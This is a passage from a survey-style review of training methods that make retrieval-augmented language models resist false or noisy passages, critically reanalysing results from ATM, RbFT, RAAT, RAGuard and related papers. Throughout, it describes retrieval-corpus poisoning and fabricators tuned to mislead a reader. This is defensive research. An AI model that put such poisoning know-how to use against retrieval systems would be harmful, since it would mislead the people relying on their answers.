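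All the adversarial readers beat the ordinarily tuned one on PopQA, so some of the benefit transferred. But the best point to stop training was round 2 judging by Natural Questions and round 1 judging by PopQA. The second-round reader may have become too specialised in the three training sets. Or it may have begun to discount passages more readily, which would hurt most on PopQA's obscure subjects, where the reader has little parametric knowledge to use instead. The scores can't separate these explanations, and a swing of 4 points between single training runs may also be partly noise.

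Over-skepticism should show up on contexts with no planted falsehoods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, ran both ATM and RetRobust on the same two newer readers, which removes the difference in model size. Each question came with five ordinarily retrieved passages. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the correct answer, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and over two retrievers.

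| Reader | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no passages | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| Untuned, with passages | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary tuning | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| RetRobust | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| ATM | 48.8 | 49.2 |

ATM did no harm on ordinary passages, and at equal size it scored slightly higher than RetRobust. It beat an untuned reader by only 3.2 points for Llama-3 and 1.2 for Qwen3, compared with 24 points over untuned Llama-2 by a similar lenient score on Natural Questions. Most of that difference comes from the contexts, since Zhu and colleagues had planted five false passages in each. Zhang and colleagues had no motive to overstate ATM's results, because they were comparing it with their own method, which scored higher than both ATM and RetRobust.

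Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, argue that elaborate robust training matters less as readers improve. They didn't run ATM, but they tested a penalty on differences in a reader's loss across types of retrieved context, which resembles ATM's divergence term. On Llama-2 7B, this penalty gave an average exact match of 46.7 over four question sets, compared with 41.7 for plain training on the top-ranked passage. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty gave 46.9 and plain training 49.2. Their test passages were ordinary search results, so the finding concerns noisy retrieval rather than deliberately false passages. Still, ATM's published gains come from Llama-2 7B, the kind of reader on which Ding and colleagues found such methods most useful. None of these papers repeats the test with planted falsehoods on a strong recent model.

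### Confusing a reader and deceiving a person

To show how the fabricator improved, Zhu and colleagues printed the passages it wrote in three successive rounds for the question of which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*. The correct answer is Padmé Amidala.

The winning passage from the first round states that she is best known as Queen Amidala, adds a rumour about a second, secret role, and ends by stating that no concrete evidence supports the rumour. The losing passage contains the full correct answer. The second-round winner gives the role as a handmaiden called "Dutchess Satine Kryze". The third-round winner gives "Padmé Naboo" and includes a warning not to confuse her with a senator named "Padmé Amidicla".

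Zhu and colleagues take this as progress towards false names that make sense as answers. The passages do hide the truth less clumsily, but "Amidicla" is a misspelling of the correct answer, and it's hard to imagine a person planting it to change anyone's beliefs about a film. Such text can still score well because the reward is based on perplexity, which depends on the probability of particular tokens. A name that begins like the correct one and ends differently may be an efficient way to make the right ending less probable. The reward doesn't depend on whether a passage is believable to a human, consistent, or written like a trustworthy source. The comparison with the frozen copy only keeps the fabricator's writing close to how a chat model already writes.

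The passages also show stylistic signs of being synthetic. Three of the six use "in conclusion" in one of their last two sentences, which is rare in a 100-word slice of Wikipedia. As with MacNoise, the false passages differ in style from the true ones, so the reader could improve by giving less weight to chatty prose. That would work on the default test and on Mixtral-8x22B, and less reliably on a writer with different habits. None of the experiments rules out this explanation, because none includes true passages rewritten in the fabricator's style.

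Another difference is that the fabricated passages need not agree with one another. The fabricator writes each one separately, and its reward does not encourage it to repeat a false answer. In the printed examples, the fabrications name several different characters in answer to the same question. A reader can do well on such passages by choosing the most common answer, but one that had learned to do so would accept a rumour that many web pages repeat. Zhu and colleagues found that ATM's accuracy fell more slowly than its rivals' as the number of fabrications rose from none to nine out of ten passages, but they did not vary whether the fabrications agreed.

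ATM's fabricator resembles an attacker who plants text in a collection to make a particular retrieval system answer wrongly. The attacker may test drafts against a similar model, as the fabricator does, and it doesn't matter to either whether a human would find the passage odd. Training a reader on text optimised to confuse it is therefore roughly the right preparation for such attacks, though the attacker may be targeting a different reader. Most false pages, however, were written by people who wanted to persuade other people, were mistaken, or were right at the time.

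ATM's reader trains in each round on the current fabricator's passages, so it might lose some of its resistance to earlier ones. *CoER* (2026) addresses this problem in defending AI systems against malicious instructions hidden in text. It trains the defending model against past attackers as well as the present one. It also starts the attacker with varied successful examples, written by two other models, so that the attacker doesn't settle early on one method. Both measures would fit ATM without much change, since its fabricator starts from a single prompt.

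### Moving the training to the retriever

All the recipes so far leave the retriever unchanged and train the reader to handle whatever passages it returns. The alternative is to train the retriever to rank false passages lower. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey, treats such training as a separate class of defence, alongside filters that act at search time.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, published in July, combine a retriever of this kind with a filter (an unrelated benchmark from 2025 has the same name). They had a language model rewrite true passages in three ways. Some rewrites add invented statements, some reverse a key fact, and some introduce a faulty step of reasoning. The retriever then trains on triples of a question q, the true passage d⁺ and a competing passage d⁻:

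L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the question and the passage. If the true passage scores 0.70 and the competitor 0.65, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the true passage scores 0.2 higher than the competitor. In 30% of the triples, the competitor is a false rewrite of the true passage, and in the rest it is a random passage. This loss trains the retriever to separate a passage from its false rewrite, which ordinary retriever training does not do.

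Kumar and colleagues knew of MacNoise but give three reasons for making new false passages. First, earlier datasets test how a reader handles conflicting evidence and don't sort their falsehoods into the three families. Second, they wanted to set the share of poisoned passages exactly, from 5% to 30%. Third, they wanted false passages for both general and medical questions, to see whether the training would transfer. The first and third reasons are sound. The second is weaker, because a researcher can take any number of false passages from an existing dataset, up to its full size, and Hong and colleagues had controlled the level of poisoning by altering passages with a set probability.

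They acknowledge that their false passages are plain rewrites that nobody optimised against the retriever, so the measured success of the attacks may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. ATM has the opposite problem, since it optimises hard against one model and its passages become less like anything a person would write.

The retriever's results are less encouraging than the summary in the paper, which states that adversarial training reduces the success of attacks. An attack succeeds when a false passage outranks the true one and the reader, GPT-4o-mini, is misled. Only questions with a false passage among the candidates count. The rates that Kumar and colleagues report for Natural Questions correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

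| Share of poisoned passages | Questions counted | Retriever trained on clean triples | Retriever trained on false rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The specially trained retriever did better than the ordinary one only at 10%, the level the main text presents in detail. Over all four levels, it let through 30 attacks, compared with 23 for the ordinary one. These numbers are too small to show that the training did harm, but they are no evidence that it helped against false passages.

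At 10% poisoning, the retriever ranked the true passage among its top five for 31.9% of questions, up from 25.9%. Some of this gain may come from memorization. Kumar and colleagues built 1,000 Natural Questions samples in total and computed this score over 1,000 questions, which suggests that they tested the retriever on questions it had trained on. They warn that the retriever "may partially memorize gold relevance for the training queries" and behave less reliably on new ones.

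The retriever's failure to demote false passages is not very surprising. It is a small model that turns each passage into a vector without consulting any other source, so it can rank a rewrite lower only if the text shows signs of rewriting or the model happens to have learned the fact. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell true passages from their rewrites by the text alone. On Natural Questions, about 84% of the passages it flagged were false, but it caught fewer than a quarter of the false ones. Hong and colleagues' discriminator caught about 69% of the MacNoise rewrites. Either Kumar and colleagues' rewrites carry fewer artifacts or their classifier learned less from its much smaller training set.

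Kumar and colleagues warn that distribution shift, the gap between the data a model trains on and the data it later meets, may weaken the retriever. It may fit the three families of rewrite and miss other kinds of falsehood, and it may rank passages poorly in subjects outside its training. On the medical collection, attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time with the special training and 0.8% without it. They do not claim that the retriever works beyond the data they tested, and they suggest using more varied falsehoods, retraining regularly on newly discovered attacks, and mixing subjects in the training set.

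To protect against unfamiliar falsehoods, Kumar and colleagues rely on their filter, which involves no training. The reader answers once with all five passages and once with each passage left out, and the filter removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the reader more certain. No attack succeeded in any run with the filter, but the reader has to answer each question six times instead of once. The tests also planted at most one false passage among the five. If two false passages agree, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, which they name as the filter's central weakness.

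## Mixing noisy, irrelevant and counterfactual passages

Zhu and colleagues trained ATM's reader only on fabricated passages. Search also returns passages that are simply irrelevant, and a reader trained only on fabrications may still copy a name from one. In RbFT, the method behind the Pink Floyd example, Tu and colleagues train readers on noisy, irrelevant and counterfactual passages together. They also report closed-book scores, which Zhu and colleagues left out, so we can check whether their readers do better with bad passages than with none.

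### Where the defects come from

Tu and colleagues drew 20,000 questions from the training portions of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and set a tenth aside for validation. For each question, a retriever called e5-base-v2 ranks the 100 best passages in Wikipedia, and the top five form the original context. The replacements come from three places:

- Noisy passages are random picks from the lower part of the same ranking, for example from below rank 50.
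- Irrelevant passages are random picks from the whole of Wikipedia.
- Counterfactual passages are rewrites of the original passages by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open chat model with 3 billion parameters.

The noisy and irrelevant passages take almost no work to make. Tu and colleagues borrowed the idea from retriever training, which uses near misses and random text as negative examples. They don't mention checking that passages from below rank 50 lack the answer, and for a famous fact, such a passage could easily contain it.

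Rewriting uses two prompts. In the first, the model receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved passages, and must produce a misleading wrong answer of the same type, such as another person or place. If the correct answer contains no entity, the model must replace a key entity in the question and use the replacement as the wrong answer. This covers questions that entity substitution has to skip, but a question about why a band replaced its singer might get another band's name as its wrong answer.

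The second prompt instructs the model to rewrite each passage in a style similar to the original's (the MacNoise prompt called for a completely different style) and to replace everything related to the correct answer with the wrong one. All the false passages for a question therefore support the same wrong answer, whereas ATM's fabrications often contradict one another.

Tu and colleagues use replacement rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The replacements in a context may all be of one kind or a random mixture of the three. The paper doesn't report how common each rate is, but if all five are equally common, about 28% of training contexts have every passage replaced and only 8% keep all five originals. Ordinary search results are probably much cleaner.

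### Label each passage, then answer anyway

RbFT trains the reader on two tasks. In one, which Tu and colleagues call Defects Detection, the reader receives the question with all five passages and labels each passage as helpful for answering the question, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. The reader can therefore compare the passages, whereas Hong and colleagues' discriminator evaluated each one separately.

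In the answering task, Utility Extraction, the reader receives a context with the same kinds of defects and must give the correct answer, even if all five passages are false. Training on these answers therefore rewards the reader for doubting the passages. Both tasks use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones.

Tu and colleagues label passages by how they obtained them, which isn't always a guide to what the passages contain. They label every original passage as helpful, although they acknowledge that top-ranked results are rarely flawless. They label a rewritten passage as incorrect even if the original didn't mention the answer, which left the rewriter nothing to falsify. Such labels reward the reader for detecting a rewrite, whether or not it introduced an error.

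### Results at each replacement rate

Tu and colleagues tested two readers on 1,000 questions from each dataset: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which also generated the false passages, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model of the same size from another company. The table shows exact match averaged over the three datasets.

| Passages given to the reader | Llama, untrained | Llama, RbFT | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, RbFT |
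|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 26.5 | | 20.8 | |
| Original five | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| Irrelevant at rate 0.4 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 |
| Counterfactual at rate 0.4 | 32.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| Noisy at rate 1.0 | 16.9 | 31.1 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Irrelevant at rate 1.0 | 7.1 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Counterfactual at rate 1.0 | 9.0 | 33.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

At a rate of 0.4, two of the five passages are false on average. This lowered the untrained Llama reader's score by 11.0 points and the trained reader's by 4.2. Training also raised the score on the original passages by 4.6 points, so it did not stop the reader from using good search results.

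Tu and colleagues compared RbFT with four other methods that mostly change how the reader works when it answers. The best of these on wholly false contexts was AstuteRAG, in which the reader reconciles the passages with its own knowledge over several rounds. It scored 19.6 with Llama, below the closed-book score of 26.5, and took 3.4 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for RbFT. The comparison doesn't include RetRobust, RAAT or a reader tuned in the ordinary way on the original passages, so it can't show how much RbFT gains from training on defective passages.

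Part of the untrained reader's low score has little to do with deception, since Llama scored 7.1 with five random passages, which offer no rival answer, and 9.0 with five false ones. The prompt tells the reader to answer from the given document, and a model that obeys may decline when the document is about something else. When Tu and colleagues asked which of two airports was closer to its city centre and supplied passages about a baseball pitcher and Paraguay, the untrained reader answered "Neither", while the trained one picked the correct airport. Exact match gives no credit for declining, so a reader that learns to always name something can score higher without getting better at judging passages. This probably explains some of the rise from 9.0 to 33.8 after training.

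### What each task adds

Tu and colleagues also trained readers on one task at a time. A reader trained only to write labels would lose its tendency to answer questions, so they also trained the labelling version on ordinary question-answering examples with the original passages. These are the exact match scores for Llama.

| Passages given to the reader | Untrained | Labels, plus answers from original passages | Answers from defective passages | Full RbFT |
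|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 43.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Irrelevant at rate 0.4 | 38.3 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Counterfactual at rate 0.4 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Irrelevant at rate 1.0 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| Counterfactual at rate 1.0 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 30.3 | 33.8 |

The reader trained only on defective contexts did slightly worse than the untrained one on the original passages, as one would expect if it had become too skeptical. The labelling version scored highest on those passages, at 49.7, but it had also received ordinary tuning. Without a reader given only the ordinary tuning, we can't tell how much the labels contributed.

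When every passage was replaced, the labelling version did slightly worse on false passages than on random ones, while readers that had practised answering from defective contexts did about 5 points better on the false ones. Learning to label a falsehood evidently doesn't keep it out of the answer, as Hong and colleagues had also found. But it is strange that false passages should be more useful to a reader than random ones.

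### Better than closed-book with every passage false

When every passage was false, the trained Llama reader beat the closed-book score by 7.3 points. The closed-book score comes from the untrained model, and tuning can raise closed-book scores too, so the gain does not by itself show that the reader extracted the truth from false passages.

Tu and colleagues report no closed-book score for the tuned reader. The closest substitute is its score of 28.2 with five random passages, because almost every correct answer there must come from parametric knowledge. By that measure, tuning accounts for 1.7 of the 7.3 points.

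Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) ran the missing control for their own recipe, RetRobust, in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. Their Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 29.6 closed-book on Natural Questions with a prompt, and 34.1 after tuning on 1,000 questions without passages. After RetRobust training it scored 33.8 with a random passage, so a random passage lowers a trained reader's score very little and is a reasonable substitute for no passage. But if tuning also gave RbFT's reader 4.5 points, it would explain more than half of the 7.3 points.

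The rest has to come from the passages, and Tu and colleagues give an example of how it could. The question asks for the Canadian city where the group that took over Roden Brothers, a maker of silver tableware, has its headquarters. The answer is Montreal. According to the passages labelled counterfactual, Thomas and Frank Roden founded the firm in Toronto, and Henry Birks and Sons took it over in 1953. The untrained reader answered Toronto and the trained one answered Montreal.

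But the buyer's name, the clue a reader needs, is still there. Roden Brothers really was a Toronto firm, and neither passage places Birks's headquarters there. The rewriter seems to have had no mention of Montreal to replace. This may happen often, since a third of the test questions come from HotpotQA, where answers require facts from more than one place. A 3-billion-parameter rewriter probably also leaves the correct answer in some passages by mistake, since even GPT-4 apparently did so in some MacNoise passages. Even a passage with only a false answer can help, because a wrong album by the right band shows the reader what kind of answer to look for.

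A third possible explanation is that the reader recognises text from the rewriter. This could not by itself lift the score above closed-book, because knowing that a passage is false doesn't supply the true answer. But it could stop the reader from copying false answers, which lowers an untrained reader's score. This explanation matters most for whether the skepticism transfers to other falsehoods.

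The scores at a rate of 0.4 suggest that something like this happens. The trained Llama reader scored 44.2 with counterfactual replacements and 44.3 with irrelevant ones, so two false passages that agreed on a wrong answer did no more harm than two random passages. The reader can recall the answers to only about a quarter of the questions. If it checked passages only against its memory, it should have fallen for the false answer on some of the others. (Leftover clues in the false passages could be hiding such a loss.)

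The counterfactual passages in the printed examples are formatted differently from the others. Each noisy or irrelevant passage begins with its title in quotation marks inside a pair of brackets, followed by the text. Both counterfactual passages lack the quotation marks, and the bracket closes only after the last word of the passage. Perhaps the rewriter returned title and text as one block, and the formatting software treated it all as the title. If this happened throughout the training and test sets, a reader could identify every counterfactual passage by its punctuation. Two passages in a figure can't establish that, but Tu and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check.

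The test would not detect a reader that relied on such traces. Tu and colleagues describe writing falsehoods with one model and one pair of prompts, and mention no separate procedure for the test set. MacNoise and *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, by contrast, use a different writer for the test set. The Qwen results don't rule out this reliance, because that reader was also trained and tested on Llama's rewrites.

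Two further measurements would help show whether the reader relies on memory or on traces left by the rewriter. The first is how often the trained reader gives the planted answer to questions it can't answer closed-book. A reader that checks passages only against memory would often give it, while one that recognises the rewriter would answer something else, but exact match gives both zero. The second is how accurately the reader labels passages for those same questions. Tu and colleagues report neither, but they offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. In their three case studies, the trained reader spreads its attention over more of the context instead of concentrating it on a misleading name, which would be consistent with any of the explanations above.

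### RetRobust: training without falsehoods

RetRobust is simpler. For each question, Yoran and colleagues give the reader one passage, which is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for some other question. The target is always the correct answer.

They tuned on only 1,000 single-step questions, which took a few hours on one graphics processor. To avoid training their reader to invent answers, they dropped questions that a much larger model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, could not answer without passages. They concede that this filter may not be enough, since the smaller reader may not know what the larger model knows. Tu and colleagues describe no such filter, although training on RbFT's wholly defective contexts could also teach a reader to invent answers.

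The table gives exact match on 500 Natural Questions items, averaged over three training runs.

| Passage at test time | Tuned without passages | Tuned on the top result | RetRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | | |
| Top search result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

The mixture clearly beat tuning on the top result only when the reader was given a random passage. With a top-ranked or low-ranked passage, the gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. Averaged over the three datasets that Yoran and colleagues trained on, the mixture's lead was 0.2 points with the top result, 0.4 with a low-ranked passage and 3.2 with a random one.

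Yoran and colleagues also examined cases in which an untuned model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result, and 37% of the time when it was random. A noisy passage can therefore mislead a model much as a false one does, by containing a wrong answer for it to copy. Training against noisy passages might also give some protection against false ones.

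### RAAT: training on the hardest version

The experiments of Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, support this to a small extent. Their recipe, RAAT, makes four versions of every question's context. One contains a true passage alone. The others add a noisy, an irrelevant or a counterfactual passage to it, and the counterfactual one is a second true passage with its answer swapped. The reader computes its loss on all four and trains on

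L = L_max + 0.1 (L_max − L_min)²

L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses. Suppose the losses are 0.3 with the true passage alone, 0.4 with an irrelevant passage added, 0.9 with a noisy one and 1.2 with a counterfactual one. The reader then trains on the counterfactual version, and the loss is 1.2 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.3)², or about 1.28. The squared term penalises a large gap between the easiest and hardest versions, so that the reader doesn't become good at one kind of context at the expense of the others. A further loss trains the reader to recognise which version it has received. Fang and colleagues found that training usually selected the noisy or the counterfactual version.

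The experiments used a Llama-2 reader with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4,500 questions and tested on 3,000 more, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives exact-match scores. The fourth row shows a reader trained on all four versions of each question without weighting.

| Training | True passage only | With irrelevant | With noisy | With counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
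| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| True passage only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| RetRobust | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four versions | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Adding a counterfactual passage lowered the score by 8.6 points for the reader trained only on true passages and by 5.4 for RetRobust, which had also never trained on false ones. The drop was about 1 point both for the reader trained on all four versions and for RAAT, so the protection came from including false passages in the training mixture. Weighting the training towards the hardest version added 2.9 points whether or not there was a false passage, so it improved the reader in general.

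The other parts of the loss mattered less. Average exact match fell by 0.5 points without the classification loss and by 0.7 without the squared term. Dropping the squared term slightly raised the score with counterfactual passages, to 82.8, but lowered the score with irrelevant ones to 79.9.

Some of the mixture's advantage may come from more training, because its reader trained on four examples for every question. That reader scored 6 points higher than the reader trained only on true passages even when the test context was the true passage alone, so there were no bad passages to resist.

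The scores are high partly because the test is easy. Fang and colleagues kept only questions for which at least two of the ten retrieved passages contained the answer, which removed about half of the Natural Questions test set. Each context held at most two passages, one of which was always true, and the test had no equivalent of RbFT's hardest setting.

The false passages at test time also came from the same kind of answer swap as those in training, which leaves mismatches. Fang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of the four versions of the context. After RAAT training, contexts with a counterfactual passage lay far from the other three kinds, which sat close together. They take this as indirect confirmation that the method works, but a reader that had learned to spot clumsy swaps would produce the same plot.

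Ding and colleagues reran RAAT and RetRobust on ordinary search results, and the benefit disappeared. The table gives exact match scores averaged over four question sets.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Random pick from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 |

With the newer reader, RAAT was almost 5 points worse than the simplest recipe. Ding and colleagues suggest that extra constraints can hinder a model that already copes well with noise. The result shows that RAAT's protection against falsehoods can come with worse performance on ordinary search results, though it doesn't measure the protection itself. They also found that readers with 3 billion parameters or fewer, such as RbFT's, learned more from passages that contain the answer, while larger readers learned more from randomly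 chosen search results.

### Finetune-RAG and its judge

*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) takes its 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news articles and technical reports rather than Wikipedia. Each example pairs an excerpt from a real document with one that GPT-4o invented. GPT-4o also wrote the target answer, using only the real excerpt. RetRobust, RAAT and MacNoise had already trained readers on imperfect retrieval results, although Lee and colleagues call their dataset the first of its kind because, they say, earlier ones assume perfect retrieval.

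They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the examples for 20 steps, roughly one pass through the data, and report that factual accuracy rose from 76.97% to 98.18%. The 21.2% gain in their summary is in percentage points. The test set is a tenth of the examples, about 165, so the number of accurate answers rose from 127 to 162.

GPT-4o judged whether answers were accurate. Its prompt contained the question, the reader's answer and the real excerpt, but not the invented one. Its instructions were to mark an answer inaccurate if it contained details missing from the real excerpt, and to accept an incomplete answer that added nothing. The score thus measures how closely a reader keeps to one excerpt. A true fact from the reader's memory counts as an error, just like a false one from the invented excerpt, and Lee and colleagues don't separate the two. An evasive answer would pass, but evasion probably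 doesn't explain the gain, because the judge's separate ratings for helpfulness stayed high.

It is also unclear how the reader can tell which excerpt is real. The prompt forbids it to use its own knowledge, and it is unlikely to have memorised a particular contract. It can check which excerpt fits the question better. Because GPT-4o writes every false excerpt, the reader could also learn to prefer the one that reads less like machine-generated text.

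The model learned so quickly that it may have relied on such an easy cue. In a second run, with the excerpts inside XML-style tags, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 95.8% after six steps, or at most 384 examples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's text may contain artifacts that real retrieval errors lack, and that pairing exactly one true excerpt with one false one is a simplification. Their motivating examples are a financial report from a similarly named company and an outdated document. Excerpts like these, written by people and true in their original context, would make a better test.

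### Recipes from late 2025 and 2026

Newer recipes differ from RbFT on whether to train on contexts with no true passage left. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes a recipe for a compressor, a model that condenses the retrieved passages before the reader sees them. The recipe adds false passages only where a passage with real evidence exists. If N passages support the answer, the chance that none of them becomes false is 1/(N + 1), so a context with four supporting passages stays free of planted errors one time in five. The paper reports that factual errors affect performance more than irrelevant passages do, which agrees with measurements by Tu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues on untrained readers.

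A compressor's job is to summarise evidence, so there is good reason not to train it on contexts that contain only false passages. A correct summary of such a context could come only from the model's memory, so training would reward the model for adding claims that no passage supports.

*OpenDecoder* (2026) mixes passages in a fixed proportion instead of a random one. It keeps the first half of the retrieved list, which holds the best search results, and replaces the second half with partly relevant passages from below the top five and irrelevant ones from the rest of the collection. The recipe can also shuffle the list so that a reader doesn't learn to favor whatever comes first, since the replacements would otherwise always be at the end. Like RetRobust, it uses no deliberately false passages.

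Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, doubt that the mixture is the main problem. They argue that structural limits on a model's attention patterns often prevent ordinary fine-tuning from teaching it to use relevant text and ignore the rest. They propose a different fine-tuning method and report that it works significantly better. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models learn suitable attention patterns from simple training. Both claims concern irrelevant text. A false passage poses a different difficulty because it is relevant, and it is reasonable for the reader to attend to it until it has some reason for doubt.

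*ARMOR* (2026) adds a step that would be useful to RbFT. A language model paraphrases each true passage into five versions, which the experimenters use to vary the share of true and noisy passages in a context. As a side effect, machine-written text is no longer a sign of a bad passage. Tu and colleagues could add paraphrases of true passages by Llama-3.2-3B to their training contexts, formatted like the false passages but labelled as helpful. A reader that relied on the rewriter's style or a misplaced bracket would then mislabel the paraphrases and be penalised in training.

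## Synthetic falsehoods compared with conflicting evidence from the web

In all the recipes so far, a program or a language model generated the false passages used for training, and the test passages were generated the same way. On the open web, retrieval can return pages written to persuade, outdated pages, forum posts that mix opinion with fact, and many pages that don't settle the question. Whether learned skepticism helps there depends on how much these pages differ from the training passages and whether readers respond to them in the same way.

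### How readers take a contradiction

The way a synthetic passage is made also affects how models respond to it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each model first answered a question without a passage and wrote out the facts behind its answer. Xie and colleagues then picked a rival answer, such as another person or city, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch. They dropped any question where a passage failed to support its answer, or where the model changed its answer after receiving its own account as evidence, which left questions on which the model had a firm answer. The model then chose between its own answer, the rival and "uncertain".

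For comparison, other passages were made by substituting entities in the model's own account. One passage made London the capital of the United States but kept the Washington Monument in the capital. ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C., although it was instructed to use the passage. The models often kept their own answers when given such passages, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 did so most. The larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna kept their own answers more often than the smaller ones, perhaps because stronger models are more sensitive to incoherent text.

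The resistance mostly disappeared when ChatGPT wrote the passages. With two ChatGPT-written passages supporting the rival answer and none supporting the model's own, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, 15.8% for PaLM 2 and below 5% for the five open models. The passages didn't have to be plausible. One said that the capital of the Kingdom of France was Néma, a town in Mauritania, that the French government's website listed it as the capital, and that the royal palace stood there. Results varied more on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, where the ratio ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the smaller Vicuna.

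Training on swaps therefore seems to teach a defence that capable models already have, which suggests that a strong modern reader would gain little from a training set made only of swaps. This fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose rewritten passages misled GPT-3.5 more than their swapped ones did.

However, some of the changed answers behind the low ratios were corrections. ChatGPT got 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrong without a passage, and Xie and colleagues kept such questions in the experiment. For the film *The Cardinal*, the remembered producer was Martin Ransohoff, and the written passage named the actual producer, Otto Preminger. Changing the answer was correct, but the ratio counts it the same as accepting Néma.

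When the context contained evidence on both sides, the models generally leaned towards their own answers. With one passage for each answer, the ratio was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, and with two for each it was 63.3% and 75.4%. With one passage for the model's answer and two against it, the ratio fell to 30.0% and 50.3%. Repeating a falsehood therefore makes a model more likely to accept it, even on questions where the model has a firm answer. This matters on the web, where the same claim may appear on many pages.

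Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, studied the opposite case, where the passage is true and the model's remembered answer is wrong. They asked each model the questions from six datasets without a passage and kept those where its answer was wrong and contradicted the dataset's own passage. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the passage says cholera. They then asked these questions again with the passage and used a trained scoring model to judge whether the new answer meant the same as the correct one.

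On average, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases, switched to the correct one in 77.0%, and gave some other wrong answer in 21.3%. The figures for the larger Mixtral model were 2.2%, 77.4% and 20.6%. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from misreading the evidence rather than rejecting it.

Kortukov and colleagues contrast this with the readers studied by Longpre and colleagues, which kept their original answers much more often. They conclude that models' tendency to ignore their documents is not a significant practical problem. But the two studies differ in more than the realism of the text. The earlier readers were T5 models, and their original answers were correct. A document can probably override a wrong guess about Tesla's illness more easily than a fact that appeared many times in the model's training data.

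Training a reader to be skeptical may make it reject some of these corrections. The usual score on clean passages would partly hide this loss, because it includes questions the reader could answer without help. Testing on the questions that Kortukov and colleagues selected would isolate it.

They also found that a model can be more likely to keep a wrong answer if the passage mentions it, a failure that entity substitution can't produce. For example, a passage on the 2016 Super Bowl states that Coldplay headlined the halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, a model that had answered Beyoncé without the passage still answered Beyoncé. On all six datasets, Llama 2 7B was more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer appeared in the passage, by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the experimenters added the wrong answer to the prompt after the words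 "Unrelated text", the share of wrong answers it kept on Natural Questions rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. Swapped and rewritten training passages are meant to leave out the original answer, but real pages often contain both answers, because a page may mention a myth to correct it or a true claim to deny it.

### What a search returns for a contested claim

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built DRUID, a dataset of 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The claims come from seven sources and cover subjects from American politics to climate science. They paired each claim with the summary of the fact-checkers' article and up to four more passages from Google and Bing results, chosen by a commercial ranking model. Two crowdworkers then labelled each of the 5,490 pairs for whether the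 passage supported the claim, refuted it, or was insufficient.

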